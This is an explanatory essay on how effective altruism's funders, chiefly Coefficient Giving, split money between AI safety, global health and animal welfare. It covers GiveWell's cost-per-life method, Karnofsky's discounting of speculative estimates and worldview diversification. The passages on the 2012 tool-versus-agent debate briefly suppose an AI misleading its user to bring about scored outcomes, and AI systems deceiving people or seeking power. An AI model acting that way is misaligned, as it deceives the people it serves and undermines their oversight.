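# Effective altruism's funders and the risk from superintelligence: how they divide their money, and what they have said in public

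## The funders and where their money goes

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out where their money or time will do the most good. It took shape about fifteen years ago and has deep roots in Silicon Valley but no leader. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) reported that the Centre for Effective Altruism supports the movement without directing it.

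Most donors start with a cause they already care about, but effective altruists try to compare problems before choosing which to fund. They call these problems cause areas, and examples include malaria, factory farming, pandemics and the risks of artificial intelligence (AI). The usual tests are importance (how many individuals the problem affects, and how badly), neglectedness (how little money it already attracts) and tractability (how much further progress money could buy). Coefficient Giving (2025), by far the largest grantmaker with ties to the movement, gives lead poisoning as a cause that did well on all three. Lead accounts for about a million deaths a year, roughly as many as malaria or tuberculosis. Philanthropists were spending only $10 million to $15 million a year on it, less than 1 per cent of what either of those diseases received. After Bangladesh's food safety authority acted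 against lead in turmeric, a follow-up study found blood lead levels about 30 per cent lower.

AI entered the same comparison because of superintelligence, an AI system that would far exceed the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Nobody has built one yet. Some funders fear that people could lose control of such a system or use it to do irreversible harm, with human extinction among the possible results. AI safety funding means grants for technical research, policy work and training that aim to lower this risk.

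Two grants from the summer of 2026 show that benefits are easier to estimate in some cause areas than in others. In August Coefficient Giving (2026) and the charity evaluator GiveWell announced $276 million for the Against Malaria Foundation, enough for some 90 million bed nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. GiveWell estimates that the nets will avert roughly 67,000 deaths, at a cost of about $4,100 per death averted. Coefficient also approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation under the researcher Geoffrey Irving that works on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what people intend. Nobody can calculate a comparable figure for that grant. For grants meant to reduce the probability of catastrophe, Coefficient relies more on intermediate goals, qualitative comparison and ranking than on formal estimates of good per dollar.

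### From GiveWell to Coefficient Giving

Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld founded GiveWell in 2007. Its researchers look for health programmes in poor countries that save or improve lives cheaply, and it directs donors' money to them. It directed $418 million in 2025, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, followed in 2011. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. Tuna gave up a reporting job at the *Wall Street Journal* to run the couple's philanthropy and spent a year interviewing hundreds of experts. Many told her to fund whatever she felt passionate about. Forbes India reported that she ignored this advice, reasoning that if most donors come from wealthy and healthy circumstances, giving by passion will miss the people who are worst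 off. In late 2025 the magazine put Moskovitz's personal fortune at $11 billion, with about $10 billion more in Good Ventures and a further sum in donor-advised funds, which are accounts that give the donor an immediate tax deduction and let the money go to charities later. By then the couple had given away more than $4 billion.

GiveWell and Good Ventures began looking for causes together, and in 2014 they named their joint project Open Philanthropy. It became an independent organisation in June 2017. The two organisations remain close, with Tuna on GiveWell's board and Hassenfeld on Coefficient's, according to a page GiveWell still updates (GiveWell 2017).

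On November 18, 2025, Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving. For most of its history, its employees had worked as "outsourced staff" for Good Ventures, as Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025) puts it, and many outsiders thought the two were one organisation. The leadership wanted a name that would make clear to other rich donors that they were welcome. The word "Open" also no longer fit. In 2014 it had referred partly to the organisation's unusual transparency. Staff then published notes from nearly every conversation they had with an expert, but they stopped as the organisation grew. When it changed its name, the organisation also turned each programme into a fund that outside donors can join.

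Outside donors now provide a significant share of Coefficient Giving's money, though most still comes from the Tuna and Moskovitz fortune through Good Ventures. In the organisation's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), Alexander Berger put total giving for 2025 at over $1 billion, up more than 50 per cent on the year before. Over $200 million of that, roughly a fifth, came from donors other than Good Ventures.

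### The other funders of AI safety

Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian programmer who helped create Skype, has funded the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) since it began in 2019. Instead of conventional grant officers, SFF uses what it calls the S-process, in which evaluators draw curves for how much good each further dollar would do at each applicant, and an algorithm allocates the money. Tallinn has firmer views on policy than most funders in the field. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) lists speed limits on AI development, certification of data centres, and off-switches among his priorities. Moskovitz joined him in funding SFF's main round in 2026. Of the $63 million that SFF recommended in that round, Tallinn was to pay $34 million and Moskovitz $29 million.

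The barrister Natalie Cargill founded Longview Philanthropy in 2018. It mainly advises wealthy donors, designing their giving plans and recommending grants for them to make, which is how it moves most of its money. Macroscopic Ventures, formerly Polaris Ventures, is a Swiss nonprofit that makes both grants and for-profit investments. In AI, it is interested in preventing misuse, in cooperation between advanced AI systems, and in the welfare of those systems. It also gives to animal causes.

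The Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) was a small fund that the Centre for Effective Altruism started in 2017, when few others made grants in AI safety. Its name reflects longtermism, the view that effects on the far future are a key moral priority. By August 2026 it had made more than 820 grants worth just under $35 million, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. Many went to individuals and to projects that had never had a grant before. The managers then closed it. Their lead explained in *Closing the LTFF* that the most exciting grants, to individuals, to companies or to work close to policy, often created legal or reputational risk for the Centre, and that the managers had other work they thought more valuable. The Transformative AI Fund, which has a new team, has taken over much of the LTFF's area of work. "Transformative AI" is Open Philanthropy's term for AI that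 brings a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

Some funders of AI safety are not part of effective altruism. The OpenAI Foundation is a nonprofit whose wealth is a large stake in OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Its "AI resilience" programme covers the safety of models, but also defence against biological and cyber attacks and the effects of AI on young people. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and his wife Wendy fund Schmidt Sciences. It supports some safety research at universities, but more of its AI portfolio goes to beneficial uses and to making AI more capable.

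Even people with close ties to effective altruism do not always embrace the label. Tuna told Forbes India that she prefers to "emphasise the ideas over the label". AFP reported that Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, was by many accounts a key figure in the movement's early days and now keeps his distance from it. Many researchers who depend on these grants would not call themselves effective altruists either. The term "EA funders" therefore describes where a group of grantmakers came from and how they compare causes, but it is a poor guide to what any one of them believes.

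### AI safety giving by funder

Manifund, an online platform where donors fund public proposals, keeps the fullest list of who gives what. These are its figures as of November 1, 2026, in millions of dollars. Many are best guesses from public information.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected 2026 | What it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 409 | 1,000 | Grantmaker, mostly for Good Ventures |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Nonprofit with a stake in OpenAI |
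| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 200 | Adviser to large donors |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | Swiss nonprofit that also invests |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | 100 | Pool of more than a dozen donors, active in Europe and Asia |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 64 | Tallinn, joined in 2026 by Moskovitz |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 45 | Shared grant rounds for several donors, including Tallinn and Moskovitz |
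| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | about 15 | 40 | Multi-donor fund for urgent gaps |
| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Science foundation of Eric and Wendy Schmidt |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 11 | Training organisation that began large-scale grants in 2026 |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | no figure | about 10 | Fund of the German investor Jan Beckers |
| Manifund | 6 | 8 | Open platform for public proposals |
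| Transformative AI Fund (formerly LTFF) | 1.2 | 4 | Small early-stage grants |

The columns add up to about $570 million for 2025 and $1.85 billion for 2026. Both sums are somewhat too high because some money is counted twice. For example, Coefficient supports BlueDot, which then makes grants of its own. The 2026 column is also less reliable than it looks. Longview's $200 million comes from a hiring page that it has since taken down. The OpenAI Foundation's $250 million is an estimate based on "more than $130 million" of grants that the foundation was finalising in June, and by November it had not published a list of them.

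Coefficient's own total for 2025 is unclear, with four different figures in circulation. Berger's letter gives $157 million for technical safety research alone, up from $46 million in 2024. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) gives $351 million, which also covers security and fieldbuilding (bringing people and organisations into the field). The public grants list of its Navigating Transformative AI Fund adds up to $324 million. Manifund reached $409 million by adding $85 million from a second fund to that $324 million. The second fund covers global catastrophic risk generally, so Manifund's total probably includes some work that has little to do with AI.

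The public lists also change. In the two weeks to October 1, 2026, the 2025 total for that second fund fell from $97 million to $85 million, apparently because staff re-dated or reclassified grants. The $160 million for Resolution is not in the database. Coefficient's own series of $168 million, $351 million and over $1 billion is the safest guide to the trend from year to year, since it uses one definition throughout. Manifund's table is better for comparing funders.

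### Coefficient's portfolio by cause

AI safety is one of about a dozen causes Coefficient funds. The table lists the sums Coefficient has announced, in millions of dollars.

| Cause | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI: technical safety, security, fieldbuilding | 168 | 351 | over 1,000 expected |
| Biosecurity | 30 | 65 | over 150 by September |
| Global health through GiveWell | about 100 | about 100 | 1,000 |
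| Other global health and wellbeing | – | – | rising, no sum announced |
| Farm animal welfare | – | – | rising, no sum announced |

Coefficient's AI giving grew faster than it had expected. In March 2026 Berger warned that this giving might not increase dramatically that year, because staff might spend their time building new organisations instead. In August alone Coefficient committed $352 million, as much as in the whole of 2025. Some of these commitments cover several years, though, including $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, and more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical laboratory.

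The GiveWell row rose even more sharply. For 2024 and 2025 it shows the yearly average of a three-year pledge of $300 million. In December 2025, Coefficient Giving's *Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026* (2025) planned $175 million for 2026, a little over a tenth of all expected giving. Seven months later, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) raised that to $1 billion. The increase, which it describes as a "one-off surge", rests mainly on expectations of more philanthropic money to come.

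Farm animals have been part of the portfolio since 2015, when Open Philanthropy hired Lewis Bollard to run a programme that mostly presses companies to improve conditions in their supply chains. The rest of global health and wellbeing includes vaccine research, lead poisoning and air quality. Coefficient Giving promised growth across all of it in *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026). For 2025, the first three rows add up to a little over $500 million out of a total of just over $1 billion, so about half the money went to these two causes, to housing and economic growth, and to any AI policy grants not included in the $351 million.

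### Does global health get much more than AI?

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, told AFP in November 2026 that it would be false to equate the movement with AI safety. He acknowledged that AI gets the most emphasis now, but said that for many years "global health and development gets much more money than AI".

According to *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (2026), about 50 per cent of the money that the movement's grantmakers and fundraisers moved in 2025 went to global health, 30 per cent to all catastrophic risks together, 10 per cent to animals and 5 per cent to climate change. The share for catastrophic risks had been about 20 per cent a year earlier. Coefficient and GiveWell accounted for some 80 per cent of the total, which would put it near $1.7 billion. Global health would then have received around $850 million and catastrophic risks, including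 biosecurity, around $500 million. The figures for earlier years are less certain. Commenters on *Historical EA funding data* (2025) traced the fall in EA grantmaking after 2022 entirely to global health, but another commenter pointed to a GiveWell forecast that would add $155 million to the count and undermine many of the conclusions. None of them disputed that global health received more than catastrophic risks.

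The claim no longer holds for 2026. GiveWell expected its grants to approach or pass $1 billion, but that figure includes most of Coefficient's $1 billion, so the two cannot be added. AI funding consists of Coefficient's separate $1 billion for AI and, if Manifund's estimates are about right, nearly $600 million from the remaining funders, even without the OpenAI Foundation and Schmidt Sciences. By the same rough arithmetic, global health money outside GiveWell came to perhaps $430 million in 2025. If it grew by half in 2026, the two causes would finish the year about level, at around $1.6 billion each. Either could turn out ahead, but no plausible count would support "much more". Without the July increase of $825 million, AI would have been well ahead.

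## The case for giving only where results can be measured

GiveWell's founders wanted to fund programmes that trials had shown to work and that somebody was still monitoring, even if another charity promised far more good per dollar. They had learned to distrust such promises. Holden Karnofsky wrote in GiveWell's *Why we can’t take expected value estimates literally (even when they’re unbiased)* (2011) that the more its staff examined an estimate of cost-effectiveness, the more unwarranted optimism they found. A donor who shares this outlook will pass over a project if the only evidence for it is an argument, even if it might do a thousand times as much good as a bed net, and that rules out most AI safety grants.

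### From a trial to a cost per life saved

One of GiveWell's worked examples is a grant to Malaria Consortium, which gives young children in Nigeria a monthly course of antimalarial medicine during peak malaria season. GiveWell's *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* puts the cost of one monthly course at $1.37. The average child receives 4.4 courses, so a season of protection costs about $6.

GiveWell then works out how many deaths the medicine prevents. About 70 per cent of malaria deaths occur in the high season, and GiveWell estimates that the medicine cuts deaths by 46 per cent. Together, these figures imply that it prevents roughly a third of a year's malaria deaths among the children who get it. GiveWell applies that reduction to the local death rate.

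The next adjustments rest more on judgement. A programme may work less well in ordinary use than it did when researchers studied it. Another funder might have paid for the medicine anyway, in which case the donation only freed that funder's money for something else. Only the difference between what happened and what would have happened without the grant (the counterfactual) counts as the grant's effect. GiveWell (2024) estimated a cost of $3,000 per life saved, or one death averted for every 500 children treated at $6 each. The cost per life saved is so much higher than the cost per child because nearly all the other children would have survived the season without the medicine.

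The same method also works for large grants. For the $57 million committed to Malaria Consortium in March 2024, GiveWell's grant table lists 7.2 million children treated and about 18,200 lives saved, at $3,132 per life.

GiveWell compares different kinds of benefit, such as a life saved and a higher income, using moral weights, which are explicit judgements about how much one kind is worth in terms of another. Its unit is the value of doubling a year's consumption for a person living on $2.15 a day. GiveWell (2026) estimates that giving cash to people that poor buys about 0.003 units per dollar, and it uses this as the benchmark for everything else it funds. Since May 2026 a programme has had to do at least 6 times as much good per dollar as the benchmark. A programme that averts a death for every $3,000 meets that threshold if averting a death is worth at least 54 units, but a donor cannot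 learn from a trial whether it is worth that much.

The threshold, or funding bar, also depends on how much money GiveWell expects to have. By November 2025, GiveWell had lowered it to 8 times the benchmark because its projected funding had risen (GiveWell, 2025). It expected the change to allow around $90 million of grants in 2026 that it might not otherwise have made.

GiveWell describes its own figures as "extremely rough" and tells readers not to take them literally. It uses them to spot large differences between programmes, and when the figures are close it also considers other things, such as a charity's track record. GiveWell used the cash programme of the charity GiveDirectly as its benchmark until new research recently led it to conclude that the programme was three to four times as cost-effective as it had thought. If the estimate for a well-studied programme can change that much,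 an estimate built on guesses could be wrong by much more.

### Why a very high estimate deserves a large discount

Karnofsky's 2011 essay criticized donors who multiply a chain of guesses to estimate each charity's expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by their likelihood, and then give to the charity with the highest estimate. Such donors often concede that their estimate is rough but argue that it is as likely to be too low as too high. Karnofsky thought giving this way was a mistake even when the estimate was unbiased.

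His simplest example was a choice between two restaurants. One has three reviews averaging 5 stars, the other has 200 averaging 4.75, and almost everybody would trust the second more. The beer-rating site BeerAdvocate applied this intuition by adding ten imaginary average reviews, at 3.66 stars, to every beer's real ones. Under that rule, the first restaurant would score 3.97 and the second 4.70.

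The ten imaginary reviews play the part of a prior, meaning what one believes before seeing the particular evidence. For charities, Karnofsky proposed a prior in the shape of a normal distribution (a bell curve) and a second bell curve for the error in the estimate. Dario Amodei, long before he ran Anthropic, worked out the mathematics for him. If the prior is centred on zero, the result is:

adjusted value = estimate × prior variance / (prior variance + error variance)

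Variance is the square of the standard deviation, which measures how widely a curve spreads. Suppose the prior has a standard deviation of 1 and somebody estimates that a grant is worth 10. If the error also has a standard deviation of 1, the two variances are equal and the estimate falls by half, to 5. Now suppose the estimate is 1,000 and the error has a standard deviation of 10. The adjusted value is 1,000 × 1 / (1 + 100), or about 10.

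Rough estimates of huge benefits usually have errors that grow with the size of the claim. Karnofsky considered an estimate of X with an error of X, so that the true value could easily be zero or twice the estimate. The adjusted value is then X / (X² + 1). A claim of 10 is worth about 0.1 and a claim of 1,000 about 0.001, so beyond a certain point, larger claims have smaller adjusted values. This was his answer to "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger demands a few dollars and threatens to harm an unimaginable number of people if refused. A naive calculation favors paying if the number is large enough. Karnofsky thought that the argument for funding work against human extinction at "any imaginable probability of success" had the same flaw.

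A related problem arises whenever a donor picks the best of many options. If ten charities all do no good, and each has an unbiased estimate whose error has a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate will be about 1.5 on average, and a donor who follows it will be disappointed. Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* explains this effect, and Coverage Critic's *The Optimizer's Curse & Wrong-Way Reductions* (2019) discusses Karnofsky's adjustment as one of the proposed solutions.

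### The 2011 exchange with Jaan Tallinn

Karnofsky wrote in GiveWell (2010) that the risks from AI were enormous and that it was a shame so many people laughed them off. But he doubted the Singularity Institute, the charity that kept asking for money to deal with them. The Institute, since renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), had Eliezer Yudkowsky as its best-known thinker. It argued that a machine far more intelligent than people would wipe out humanity unless its designers gave it goals in harmony with human values. It called a machine with such goals "Friendly".

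In May 2011 Karnofsky discussed this by phone with Jaan Tallinn, who supported the Institute, with Amodei also on the call. *Phone conversation, 5/10/11* (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011) contains an edited transcript and six weeks of emails. Tallinn put the probability of "us dying from an AGI disaster" in double digits, where AGI (artificial general intelligence) means a machine that outdoes people in every relevant field. He compared himself to someone with a terminal disease, for whom an imperfect search for a cure is better than none. He also gave at least a 10 per cent chance that AGI would arrive within two decades, an estimate Karnofsky did not find unreasonable.

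They disagreed about whether anything done in 2011 could help. The Institute's research seemed to Karnofsky "a bit like trying to design Facebook before the Internet was in use". Tallinn said it was more like defusing a bomb. Amodei objected that there might be no bomb, or one so different from what they imagined that their efforts would set it off. Karnofsky added that people who know nothing about bombs may have nothing useful to tell the bomb squad.

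Most of the emails concern what Karnofsky called a "Google Maps AGI". Google Maps compares routes, scores them and displays the best one, but it does not drive the car. Karnofsky sketched a few lines of code for a far more powerful program that worked the same way. It would predict the outcome of every possible action, score each outcome and report the best one to its user. Tallinn replied that a programmer could turn this into an agent by adding a loop that carried out the recommendations, and that competition would push developers to do so. He argued that the Institute's work would be worthless only if the first AGI was of this kind, had no side effects and was never used to build anything else. He gave that combination a less than 10 per cent chance because it had "too many ANDs". Karnofsky answered that this was not quite his position. He thought the most likely outcome was that narrower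 AI tools would make the Institute's research obsolete before any AGI existed.

### The 2012 critique

A year later Karnofsky (2012), in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, explained why GiveWell would not recommend the charity. He thought that even if the Institute built an AI it believed to be Friendly, and a hundred brilliant people checked the proof, the chance of disaster would be above 90 per cent, because complex plans usually fail when nobody can test them along the way. He also faulted the Institute for ignoring the difference between a "tool" like Google Maps and an "agent" that acts by itself. He argued that nearly all existing software could run as a tool and that a tool would be much safer, so the Institute's focus on Friendly agents might even increase the danger. He also thought it more than 90 per cent likely that the Institute's distinction between Friendly and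 Unfriendly goals would prove irrelevant to the AI that people eventually built.

The rest of the critique was about the organisation. It had few impressive endorsements and no clear measures of success, and its staff appeared to believe without good evidence that they were unusually rational. They spent much of their time on blog posts and training in rationality. In 2009 it had lost $118,803 to theft, more than a fifth of that year's budget. Karnofsky thought withholding money would probably do more for the Institute's mission than giving it. Donors who cared about human extinction could put their money in a donor-advised fund and wait for a better organisation.

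He did not reject the cause. Reducing the risk of global catastrophe was "a relatively high-potential cause", and he planned to investigate it.

### What Yudkowsky and Muehlhauser replied

Yudkowsky (2012), in *Reply to Holden on ‘Tool AI’*, argued that "just make suggestions" is an instruction in English that is hard to turn into mathematics. A program that picks the best plan for its user needs some measure of "best". A program scored on accurate predictions may favour predictions that come true because people believe them, and one scored on good outcomes may mislead the user to bring them about. People may also be unable to check the advice. A chess computer asked to justify a move can offer only a tree of billions of positions, and a biologist may have no way to confirm that a suggested protein will fold as predicted.

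Designing a safe tool would therefore require much the same specialists as designing a safe agent. Yudkowsky also disputed that software normally waits for approval. A car adjusts its fuel mix without asking the driver, and trading programs place orders in microseconds. To explain why the Institute had not discussed tools, he listed eminent AI researchers who had considered the problem and not thought of that solution either.

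Luke Muehlhauser, who had recently become the Institute's executive director, read Karnofsky's draft before publication. He agreed that some of the complaints were correct, especially those about past competence, and that the Institute had never clearly answered the others in writing. Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* disputed the charge that the Institute's work depended on one unlikely scenario. He wrote that the team it wanted would not bet on a single theory of Friendliness, and that its members would become experts in, among other things, which research was likely to stay relevant as AI changed. In the discussion below the reply, he said that the Institute was hiring a bookkeeper so that an accountant could audit it. Karnofsky was not persuaded. He answered that the broader a charity's mission is, the more impressive the organisation has to be, because donors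 have fewer specific results to judge it by.

### Which objections aged well

The prediction about tools looked good for a while. *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction?* (2023) gives Karnofsky credit for partly foreseeing chatbots, which answer questions and leave people to act. But it judges that a rival prediction was winning. The writer Gwern had expected agents to prevail because they would be worth more economically, and by 2023 developers were turning chatbots into agents as fast as they could. AI agents now carry out long tasks with little supervision, so Tallinn was right about where competition would lead. Karnofsky had already partly changed his mind by 2016. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he wrote that newer training methods might make agents easier to build than tools and made it extremely hard to see how a system reached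 its answers. He had also been wrong to assume that AI researchers who ignored the Institute must have strong reasons.

His doubts about the Institute's theory have held up better. Its researchers used to illustrate the danger with an enchanted broom that is told to fill a cauldron and floods the room, because it pursues its formal goal to the extreme. Commenters in the 2023 discussion pointed out that chatbots do not behave like that. Chatbots learned to interpret requests by imitating human writing, without anybody specifying human values in mathematics, and they mostly respond with common sense. In 2012 Karnofsky had guessed that intelligence and helpfulness might prove hard to separate in practice, and for chatbots he was largely right. The same commenters still worried about AI systems that deceive people or seek power, which common sense in following instructions does not rule out.

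The complaints about management were fair, as Muehlhauser had accepted. By 2016 Karnofsky thought that MIRI had dealt with some of them.

### Does the view rule out preventing what has never happened?

In its strictest form, the case for giving only where results can be measured rules out alignment research. A malaria trial has a comparison group of children who did not get the medicine, but nobody can observe a world in which alignment research never took place. The Economist observed in 2026 that such research has no measurable counterfactual. The same is true of any attempt to prevent an unprecedented catastrophe, however likely the catastrophe and however sensible the attempt.

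GiveWell's practice is looser than that. It reported that $309 million of its 2025 grants, about three quarters of the total, went to programmes outside its Top Charities. Karnofsky's formula does not require a trial either. It penalises error, which a donor can reduce by finding several independent reasons to believe the same thing, as Karnofsky recommended.

A commenter on Muehlhauser's reply raised a deeper objection, that large consequences do not make a claim improbable. Global warming has enormous consequences, but standard physics predicts that carbon dioxide will trap heat, so nobody should demand extraordinary proof before believing it. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks an AI catastrophe is unlikely merely because it would be so terrible. It is a weaker defence of the Institute, because Karnofsky mainly doubted how much good a donation would do. A danger can be real even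 if a particular charity has no idea how to reduce it, so each grant still has to be defended against the bomb squad argument.

### Is the prior justified?

The weakest part of the argument is the bell-curve prior. In the example above, the estimate of 1,000 had an error of only 10, or about 1 per cent. The formula still cut the estimate by 99 per cent, because under a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, a true value anywhere near 1,000 is practically impossible. Anyone who obtained such a precise measurement would conclude that the prior was wrong.

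Karnofsky also allowed for a log-normal prior, in which values vary by multiples and very large ones are rare but possible. The formula then applies to the logarithm of the value. If a typical action is worth 1, and one standard deviation is a factor of ten for both the prior and the error, an estimate of 1,000 shrinks to a median of about 32 and a mean of about 120.

The philosopher Toby Ord, commenting on the 2011 essay on behalf of the charity-advice group Giving What We Can, agreed that donors should adjust their estimates but doubted that either curve was right for the extreme cases. He noted that even health programmes do not fit a log-normal curve exactly, since some do harm and others save more money than they cost. He also thought Karnofsky had not separated the question of whether to maximise expected value from the question of how to calculate it. Amodei defended the essay on practical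 grounds. He wrote that expected value might be the right goal in theory, but that explicit calculations of it usually mislead because they are too hard to do well, and that intuition and rules of thumb often come closer.

Another commenter, David Barry, showed how much depends on the choice of prior. He started from a published estimate that treating schistosomiasis, a parasitic disease, could save a life for about $100, and assumed that only the best 5 per cent of charities in the field did that well. A typical charity would then save a life for $260 if the middle 95 per cent differed in cost-effectiveness by a factor of 10, and for $4,500 if they differed by a factor of 10,000. The two factors were guesses about how GiveWell and its critics saw the world.

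Karnofsky had no formula for choosing between them. He could not say whether to compare a deworming charity with other deworming charities, all health charities or all charities, and he did not have the averages for any of these groups. He relied on intuition instead, and admitted in the 2011 essay that people who do this may just be believing what suits them.

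## The case for dividing money between worldviews

Karnofsky never found a principled way to choose the prior his 2011 adjustment relied on. He and his colleagues at Open Philanthropy faced the same problem on a larger scale when allocating billions of dollars, because the best cause depended on what they assumed about animals, future people and weak evidence. They decided to divide the money between several sets of assumptions rather than keep looking for the correct one. The organisation, now called Coefficient Giving, still does this.

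### The three tests

Coefficient Giving chooses its causes by the usual tests of importance, neglectedness and tractability. Its *Strategic Cause Selection* compares cancer with tuberculosis to show how far funding can diverge from the size of a problem. Cancer kills about eight times as many people but receives about a hundred times as much research money.

The staff now give more weight to importance and less to tractability than they did a decade ago, because they found tractability hard to predict. For example, they backed the "Yes In My Backyard" (YIMBY) movement for more housing when zoning reform looked nearly hopeless, and it later won major rule changes in New York and California.

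The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours gave each test a definition precise enough to multiply. In 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact*, the good done by an extra dollar is the product of three terms:

good done / extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

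The terms correspond to importance, tractability and neglectedness, in that order. For tractability, *Changes to how 80,000 Hours prioritises the world’s problems* suggests imagining that the resources double. This might cut the damage by 10 to 100 per cent where progress is easy, but by only 1 per cent where it is slow.

In round numbers, malaria kills 600,000 people a year, and the world spends $4 billion a year fighting it. If doubling that spending would prevent a quarter of the deaths, the extra $4 billion would save 150,000 lives, or one for every $27,000. GiveWell's grants do several times better because this calculation describes the average extra dollar in a field, and a good grantmaker beats the average.

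Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that superintelligence kills all 8 billion people alive, which is 80 million deaths in expectation. The funders on Manifund's list expected to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. If doubling that amount removed 1 per cent of the risk, it would save 800,000 lives in expectation, or one for every $2,300. If it removed only 0.01 per cent of the risk, each life would cost $230,000 to save. Spending on AI is therefore roughly ten times better or ten times worse than spending on malaria, depending on how much of the risk the extra money would remove, which nobody can measure.

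The example also illustrates what happens when a cause stops being neglected. In 2025 the same funders gave about $570 million. If doubling that amount would still have removed 1 per cent of the risk, saving a life through AI work would have cost about $700, three times as much as a year earlier, simply because funders were giving more.

In practice the factors are hard to separate. The percentage increase in resources appears in two of the three terms and cancels out. Funders who know what share of a problem the next million dollars will solve don't need to know how much others are spending. Without that knowledge, they are guessing at tractability anyway. On the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, *tlevin’s quick takes* called the concept of neglectedness "a disaster for EA", admittedly as hyperbole, and advised people to look directly at importance and at tractability at current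 margins. Neglectedness is still a useful shortcut for a first pass through hundreds of causes, but it relies on diminishing returns, and a research field with three people may gain more from its tenth member than from its fourth.

Coefficient Giving does not require a field to be neglected. It will stay in a crowded field if the problem is large enough and its specialists can find gaps. Otherwise it may spin the programme out or wind it down, supporting the grantees during the transition.

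### Why not back the best guess?

In December 2016 Karnofsky used "worldview" to mean a set of highly debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. A worldview can mix beliefs about facts, morality and how to reason under uncertainty, which are often hard to disentangle. It can include a view on how much a chicken matters, or a person who might live in a thousand years.

His example in *Worldview Diversification (2016)* compared bed nets with campaigns to get hens out of cages. The Against Malaria Foundation could save a year of human life for about $100, while the campaigns could spare over 200 hens from cages per dollar. If each hen gained two years that were 25 per cent better, a dollar bought the equivalent of 100 hen-years. Somebody who values a hen's year and a human's equally should conclude that the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good. Somebody who values a human year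 100 times as much should still favour the campaigns by a factor of 100, and somebody who gives chickens no moral weight should think the campaigns worthless. The two options would do about the same amount of good only if the true ratio between the value of a human year and a hen year fell in a narrow range, and there is no reason to expect that.

This is an argument for giving all the money to one worldview, and Karnofsky took it seriously. He noted that investors diversify because losing all their money would ruin them, whereas a philanthropist who accomplishes nothing suffers no comparable disaster and so can take more risk. But he gave four reasons for dividing the money.

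Karnofsky expected strongly diminishing returns. He guessed that ten times as much money for causes such as farm animal welfare or AI risk would do only about twice as much good. Suppose there are ten worldviews, nine of which would each yield 1 unit of good from an equal share of the budget, while the best would yield 5. Spreading the money produces 14 units, compared with 10 from giving everything to the best. Karnofsky acknowledged that the argument depends on the worldviews being fairly close in how much good they would do. On his numbers, concentrating the money does more good once the best worldview is more than nine times as good as each of the others.

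Fairness was another reason. Karnofsky thought that if people with incompatible values had to agree on a rule before learning which of them would be rich, they would want the rich one to put some money into everybody's favourite cause, up to the point of diminishing returns. The rich person would lose only about half of what the money could have done for their own cause, and everybody else would gain a great deal.

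Staff who already know several fields can also move quickly if the organisation changes its mind, which economists call option value. A funder learns something if ten long shots in different fields all fail, whereas with only one it cannot tell bad judgement from bad luck. Karnofsky did not recommend diversification to somebody giving $100 or even $100,000 a year, or to anyone highly confident that one cause is far better than the rest.

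### Buckets and bargains

In 2018 Open Philanthropy published a plan to put this into practice. It would divide its capital into "buckets" and judge the grants from each by a different standard. A "long-termist" bucket would fund work towards good outcomes for civilisation over many generations. A "near-termist, human-centric" bucket would fund work to help people over the next few decades, and a "near-termist, animal-inclusive" one would cover animals as well.

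According to the plan, the staff did not simply assign probabilities to the moral views and take an average, because the result depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose you think it equally likely that a chicken matters 1 per cent as much as a human and that it does not matter at all. Measured in human lives, a chicken is worth 0.5 per cent of a human on average. Measured in chicken lives, a human is worth 100 chickens on one view and some astronomical number on the other, say a billion, so the average is about 500 million. Most of the money would go to chickens under the first calculation and almost none under the second. The staff found the first more intuitive but knew of no clear principle for choosing it.

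Shortly after the organisation changed its name, Alexander Berger wrote in the *Stanford Social Innovation Review* that most attempts to put animals and humans on one scale lead to "all-or-nothing allocations". His organisation therefore uses shared units within each portfolio area and divides the budget between areas by how much weight it gives the values behind each.

Deciding how much each bucket should get is harder. In the 2018 plan, the staff wrote that an equal split would be "blunt and unprincipled". They wanted to take account of how plausible each worldview was, how much was at stake if it was right, and what bargains its supporters might strike. They also wanted room for exceptional opportunities, such as a hypothetical treatment that could improve 2 million years of human life for $1 million, a thousand times better than the usual health grant. On the moral weights in their example,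 the treatment would still do less than half as much good per dollar as ordinary work to help hens, but they thought there was a strong intuitive case for funding it.

A simple model gives an idea of how such a split could work. If each doubling of the money in a cause brings the same additional benefit, returns are logarithmic. Give one cause a weight of 60 and another a weight of 40, and let x and y be the millions of dollars they receive:

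value = 60 × ln(x) + 40 × ln(y)

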